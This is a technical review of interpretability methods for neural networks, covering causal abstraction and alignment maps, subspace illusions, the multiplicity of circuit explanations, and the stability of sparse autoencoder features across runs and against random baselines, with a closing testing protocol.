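
Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report one success of this method. A network received two pairs of objects and had to determine whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in only one. The expected algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but after rotating the layer's coordinates, they could match them to groups of the new coordinates.

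Unlike the swaps in the adding network, this search uses training to produce the outputs the researcher wants, and it may produce them in a way that has little to do with how the network normally works.

### How a map can do the network's work

A rotation is a simple example of an alignment map, which converts activations into new coordinates and back without losing information. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

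- **The inputs can be listed.** This is true of texts and of digital images, though not of arbitrary real numbers.
- **No information is lost.** Two different inputs never have the same activations in any layer.
- **Every output is reachable.** For each layer and each possible output, some activation makes the network give that output.
- **The network is big enough.** Its layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each.
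- **The network solves the task.** Without any intervention, it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. The map first assigns every input its own code number and stores that code in every coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the input and work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.

Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 have the code 17 and the inputs 4, 3, 8 have the code 52. In the new coordinates, their activations are (17, 17) and (52, 52). If the first coordinate is supposed to carry x + y, replacing its value in the first activation with the value from the second gives (52, 17), which no input produces. The map must convert this pair back into some activation, but nothing restricts which one. The new x + y is 7, from the code 52, and z is still 3, from the code 17, so the answer should be 10. The map therefore uses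 an activation for which the network outputs 10. There are always enough unused activations, because the inputs can be listed but there are too many real numbers to list.

With such a map, the network passes every test even if it never computes x + y, because the map computes the right answer and the network only outputs it.

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that training can find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps on real networks, including Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The language models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. If a swap changes this variable, the answer should change to the other name.

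With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, because these models cannot solve the task. Accuracy was also high on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. But training does not always find a map that gives high accuracy. On the task with two pairs of objects, one proposed algorithm copied the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

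### What changes with linear maps

A linear map applies the same weighted sums to every activation, so it cannot contain a separate entry for each combination. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

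The clearest comparison used networks whose algorithms the researchers had chosen. For any true-or-false conditions A, B and C, the formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" give the same answer, but they have different intermediate steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained one network to use the steps of the first formula and another to use those of the second, then tested each network for both sets of steps.

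| Network trained to use | Score for its own formula | Score for the other formula |
|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| B and (A or C) | about 1 | about 0.65 |

These results used linear maps, which identified the right formula both times. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly on both networks.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence for their interpretation. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

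### Directions that only seem to carry a variable

A linear search can also find a direction that passes the test without contributing to the network's normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues described one such case, the subspace illusion. It can arise when one number varies with a property but doesn't affect the output, and another number could affect the output but is normally inactive.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the verb plural if it rose above zero, but it is 0 for every ordinary sentence. The network chooses the right verb in some other way. The base is a singular sentence with the activation (−1, 0), and the source is a plural sentence with the activation (1, 0).

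| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | None |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | Becomes plural |

Swapping along the diagonal direction uses the first number to move the second to a value it never normally has, which makes the direction appear to represent grammatical number. In this example, swapping the two numbers separately shows that the appearance is misleading.

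Parasite features work in the same way, except that both directions are active on ordinary inputs and represent different things. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine a model with an extra neuron that records whether a subject is male or female. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But a direction halfway between the neuron and the direction that controls verbs could make it look as if changing "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are", although English has no such rule and the model hasn't learned one. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, searches using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found features of this kind in pretrained models.

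Defenders of distributed alignment search have replied that the directions it finds still let researchers predict and control the output, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports. That is a good defence if control is the aim, but someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses its verbs would still get a wrong answer.

### Many explanations for one small network

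In all these problems, an interpretation passes the tests for the wrong reasons. Méloux and colleagues asked how many interpretations pass at all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the exclusive-or problem. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections that can run alone.

The study found 85 different circuits that solved the problem perfectly. A reading of a circuit treats each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and is consistent if the gates agree with the units' activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543.

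Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are 56 formulas for exclusive-or, built from "and", "or" and "not", that could fit into the network. For example, "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers by different steps. They tested only two formulas. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

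Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and networks rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic problems at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off at about four problems.

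These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a more demanding task might allow fewer alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models must show why.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because several may be equally simple. It would also be odd to reject an explanation only because it needs one more unit than its rival. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) maintain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that each network still has one true explanation. They require an interpretation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This is sensible, but to compare an algorithm's steps with activations, a researcher again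 has to choose a map between them.

### When analysts make different choices

In a large model, researchers cannot check every circuit, so they use software that estimates which connections matter most. They have to decide how to switch off connections, how to score the result and how many connections to keep. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such decisions affect the conclusion. This matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. A circuit would be poor evidence in that documentation if a second competent analyst would have reported a different one.

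Mahale used GPT-2 small and the same kind of task as the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Mahale varied seven choices, each with options taken from published software. Of the 15,840 possible combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mainly used and how large it was.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections.

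Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The software therefore finds something real, but more than a quarter of the pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. If everyone had used the same scoring method, which was the most influential choice, the original figure would have fallen only to 59.4%.

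To check whether the circuits were different parts of the network doing the same job, Mahale compared which prompts each got right. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy, so they were not interchangeable. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale left out more than half of the combinations because they produced no circuit.

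### Which interpretations to accept

One response to the non-linear representation dilemma is to limit how complex the map can be. The networks trained on known formulas support this, because only the linear maps identified the right formula. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses in a non-linear form. However, small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, do use such forms. They can store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation and its position in the activation's size. Limiting the map's complexity therefore relies on an unproven assumption about how a network encodes information. It also doesn't rule out subspace illusions or parasite features, which need only a linear map.

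Researchers can also test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. Even complex maps now failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one still did reasonably well. A lookup table has no entries for names missing from its training set, so testing on new names is a good way to address the perfect scores on random networks.

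Testing on new words works less well against parasite features. A neuron that separates "man" from "woman" may also separate "king" from "queen", and then a false link between gender and verbs would pass the test on new words too. To expose the false link, a researcher has to test the parts of the direction separately or look for a prediction that the false interpretation gets wrong without any swap. For example, if gender controlled the verb, the model would write "the woman are".

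The third response is to ask what makes a map legitimate. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a strange map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets researchers control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects, which stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. A researcher can work out the missing value from the other two, so there is a map that turns the circuit into the expected algorithm. Under that map, however, to change the result for the first pair she has to rewrite the rule that produces the final answer as well as change a number.

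Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs and after further training. If a child learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the expected algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The algorithm can support such predictions only if researchers match it to states that the network uses on new inputs. This condition fits Harding's requirement that the network use the information a state carries, but it does not give researchers a rule for choosing a map. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on the map to differ between kinds of system and task.

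Together, these responses deal well with lookup tables, but many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found remain possible. The exclusive-or problem has only four combinations of inputs, so there are no new combinations on which the explanations could predict different outputs. Further training might distinguish some of them, if they predict different changes. The choice between the rest doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the network, but someone who wants to know which steps it really takes may have no evidence for choosing one.

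## Checking an interpretation against repeat runs and random baselines

Suppose an SAE trained on SmartCredit has an entry that responds to late payments. The entry has a good label, and removing it changes the credit scores as expected. The bank then trains a second SAE on the same activations and finds no entry like it. The first entry may depend more on the random weights its training started from than on SmartCredit. Researchers can check for this by repeating the training. They can also apply the same method to an untrained network to see how good the results look there.

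### Matching entries between runs

The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match entries by their directions. For directions of length 1, the cosine similarity is the dot product. The usual rule counts an entry as shared if some entry in the other dictionary has a similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Here is an example with two entries in each run:

| | Run 2: (0.96, 0.28) | Run 2: (−0.8, 0.6) |
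|---|---|---|
| Run 1: (1, 0) | 0.96 | −0.80 |
| Run 1: (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The entry (1, 0) has a match, but (0, 1) does not, because its best similarity is 0.60. The sharing rate is 50%.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which would be a loose standard in two dimensions but is much stricter in a real layer. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.035.

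Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one, once by direction and once by encoder weights. An entry counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights.

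Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine such SAEs, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Unshared entries tended to have worse labels, but some had good ones. For example, the label for an entry that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865, yet the entry matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful description of the activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

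Training on more data makes dictionaries more alike, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much data is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from SAEs trained on 500 million. But in one SAE design, only 2% of the entries learned from 5 million tokens matched entries learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

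### Unstable entries in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. For every entry in one SAE, they computed

reappearance rate = number of other runs with a match / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of entries were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

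Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable entries from the reconstruction did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They removed random sets of each kind, with four times as many unstable entries because those are active less often.

An unstable entry may still reflect something in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by training SAEs on artificial activations of 32 numbers, built from 100 known directions. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane, and the other 80 were not restricted in this way. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different pairs of directions can be combined to give any point in a plane, so different runs can learn different pairs. An SAE can therefore recover the plane, which is in the data,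 without recovering the 20 directions.

GPT-2's unstable entries also span similar subspaces in different runs, but these subspaces effectively use about 60% of the layer's dimensions, far more than a plane would. The artificial data show that shared subspaces can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other entries may be unstable for other reasons. When unstable entries span a similar subspace in each run, a researcher has good reason to interpret the subspace as a whole rather than name its individual entries.

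### The most important entries can be the least stable

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in several models, the most important entries reappear less reliably across runs than other entries do. The study measured an entry's importance by setting its strength to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

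The cause is extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They stretch the collection of activations along one direction, which is called the first principal component because the activations vary most along it. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation.

This direction is easy to find, but a dictionary can represent it in many ways. Suppose it is the first of three coordinates and an activation has the value 10 along it. Three dictionaries could rebuild that activation exactly:

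(10, 0, 0) = 10 × (1, 0, 0)

(10, 0, 0) = 8.33 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 8.33 × (0.6, −0.8, 0)

(10, 0, 0) = 8.33 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 8.33 × (0.6, 0, −0.8)

In the second and third lines, the parts that point away from the dominant direction cancel. No entry in one line reaches a similarity of 0.7 with an entry in another, so the matching rule would give no matches between lines. For a TopK SAE that may use 64 entries, the error does not favor the first solution, because it is zero in all three.

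The cancellation also makes these entries look more important than they are. Removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the second line leaves (5, −6.67, 0), which has lost half of the dominant value and gained a large false value in the second coordinate. To test whether this happens in real models, the study removed only the part of each top entry's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, removing that part alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage that removing the whole entries did.

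The remedy is to subtract the dominant component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The table shows the share of entries with a match in another run.

| Model | Top 50 before | Top 50 after | Whole dictionary before | Whole dictionary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
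| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

Across the affected models, the share of top-50 entries that matched between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The change was hardly necessary for Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction is weakest. The rates for whole dictionaries changed much less, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is unstable but not why so many ordinary entries differ between runs.

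An L1 penalty also helps, because it favours a low total strength. In the example, the single entry needs a total strength of 10 and each pair needs 16.7. Adding the penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and the error outside the dominant direction by less than 1%. For an existing dictionary, researchers can exclude entries that partly follow the dominant direction from the ranking.

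Part of the problem comes from setting strengths to zero. When the study instead replaced each strength with another of the entry's usual non-zero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared even without the remedy. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% were shared in the same test, so the choice of ablation doesn't fully explain the problem.

The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If it accounts for a share w of the variation and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

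share unexplained overall ≈ (1 − w) × share unexplained outside the dominant direction

When the dominant direction holds 99% of the variation (w = 0.99), an SAE that misses 20% of the rest can still explain 99.8% of the total. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

### Networks with random weights

An entry that reappears in every run could still reflect the text rather than anything the network learned from it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 entries from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters,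 the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In small models, the random versions scored lower.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so even repetitions of the same word had unrelated embeddings. The label scores fell almost to chance. This helps explain the main result. In a network with random weights, "river" still has the same embedding every time it occurs, so an SAE can find an entry for it and a language model can label that entry correctly.

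Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the entry's activity that falls on token i. An entry that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "river", "stream", "lake" and "creek" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it tended to stay low. High entropy does not prove that an entry is abstract, since an entry could also respond to unrelated words, but the measure picked up a difference that the label scores missed.

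Gerasimov and colleagues also found a difference across repeat runs when they compared SAEs for the trained GPT-2 with SAEs for a copy with random weights. Labels for the random copy's SAE entries could still get high scores, but few of those entries were stable from run to run.

### Planted features and random dictionaries

A researcher can also test the method on artificial activations whose features she has chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 features, and some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real models. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

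All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the planted features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a design called Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Because there are so many directions in so few dimensions, different sets of 20 directions can come close to the same activation, and a design can reconstruct it well without finding the right set.

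Even when Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with partly random ones. In the most successful version, each dictionary direction started at random and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

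| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the country that the model associates with Paris while keeping its language the same.

These dictionaries were only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can choose u freely among the directions at right angles to r. This leaves training a lot of room to learn, and the encoder had no such limit. Dictionaries whose directions could not move did worse on most tests. With one design they explained 58% of the variance, and their scores for changing facts were between 0.57 and 0.62. But they matched a trained dictionary at predicting concepts from one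 entry, scoring 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The results show that a dictionary can reconstruct well and have entries with good labels without having found the network's own features, contrary to a common argument. SAEs may still find something real. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more in trained networks than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs. The planted features also occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text.

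### Making dictionaries more consistent

Several groups have changed the training method so that repeat runs agree. Nelson and colleagues point out that two SAEs with the same dictionary can still describe an activation with different strengths, as in the example of the three SmartCredit directions that add up to zero, so agreement on the directions is not enough. They therefore also measured overlap, which is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

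They made three changes to a TopK SAE. The first allowed negative strengths, the second discouraged entries that are active together from having similar directions, and the third replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They added the changes one at a time, as the table shows.

| Version | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
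|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| And with less similar directions | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| And with a five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly consistent. On Pythia, it had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap, and the most consistent version reconstructed less accurately than ordinary TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on Pythia fails to find the best solution.

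*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) drops the encoder. For every activation, its method searches for the best combination of entries, then adjusts their strengths to undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty. It also penalises entries that are active together for having similar directions. In 16 artificial settings, it recovered the planted features almost perfectly, even in cases with many features of very unequal frequency, where ordinary SAEs failed.

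On two vision models and two small language models, the directions of matched entries in different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average for six SAE designs, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure. Training with the search requires more computation, and Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters.

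Their artificial data also support using repeat runs as a check. Methods whose runs agreed had usually recovered the planted features, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. But runs can also agree because a method makes the same mistake every time, so consistency is good evidence but doesn't prove that the method found the right features.

Jedryszek and Crook tested a simpler method, which penalises large weights in the SAE. In Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of entries that met the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with an entry also had the expected effect more often, in 13.0% of attempts instead of 6.3%. These figures cover only the roughly 10% of entries that survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

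The older ReLU design with an L1 penalty involves a similar trade-off. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable entries with this design, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at about the same sparsity. They avoided most of this loss by pooling entries from several TopK runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often and briefly training the resulting dictionary, but this method requires training many SAEs to obtain one.

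### A protocol for testing a dictionary

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed. For each entry that supports the interpretation, report the share of other runs in which it reappears. If it rarely does, test whether the subspace it belongs to reappears, and interpret that instead. Check that the seeds really differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which could make separate dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would.

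2. Repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling, on a copy of the network with random weights. Also train a dictionary whose directions stay fixed at random values. If the label scores are about as high in these controls, they are not evidence that the network learned the features.

3. Plant known features in artificial activations with a realistic number of dimensions, dictionary size and range of frequencies. Count how many the SAE recovers, and report common and rare features separately. If it misses most of the rare ones, the absence of an entry for a rare concept says little about the real network.

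4. Find out how much of the variation lies along the first principal component. If the share is large, report the reconstruction error outside that direction as well as the total. Before ranking entries by importance, remove the component or exclude the entries that partly follow it, and check whether the ranking changes with a different kind of ablation.
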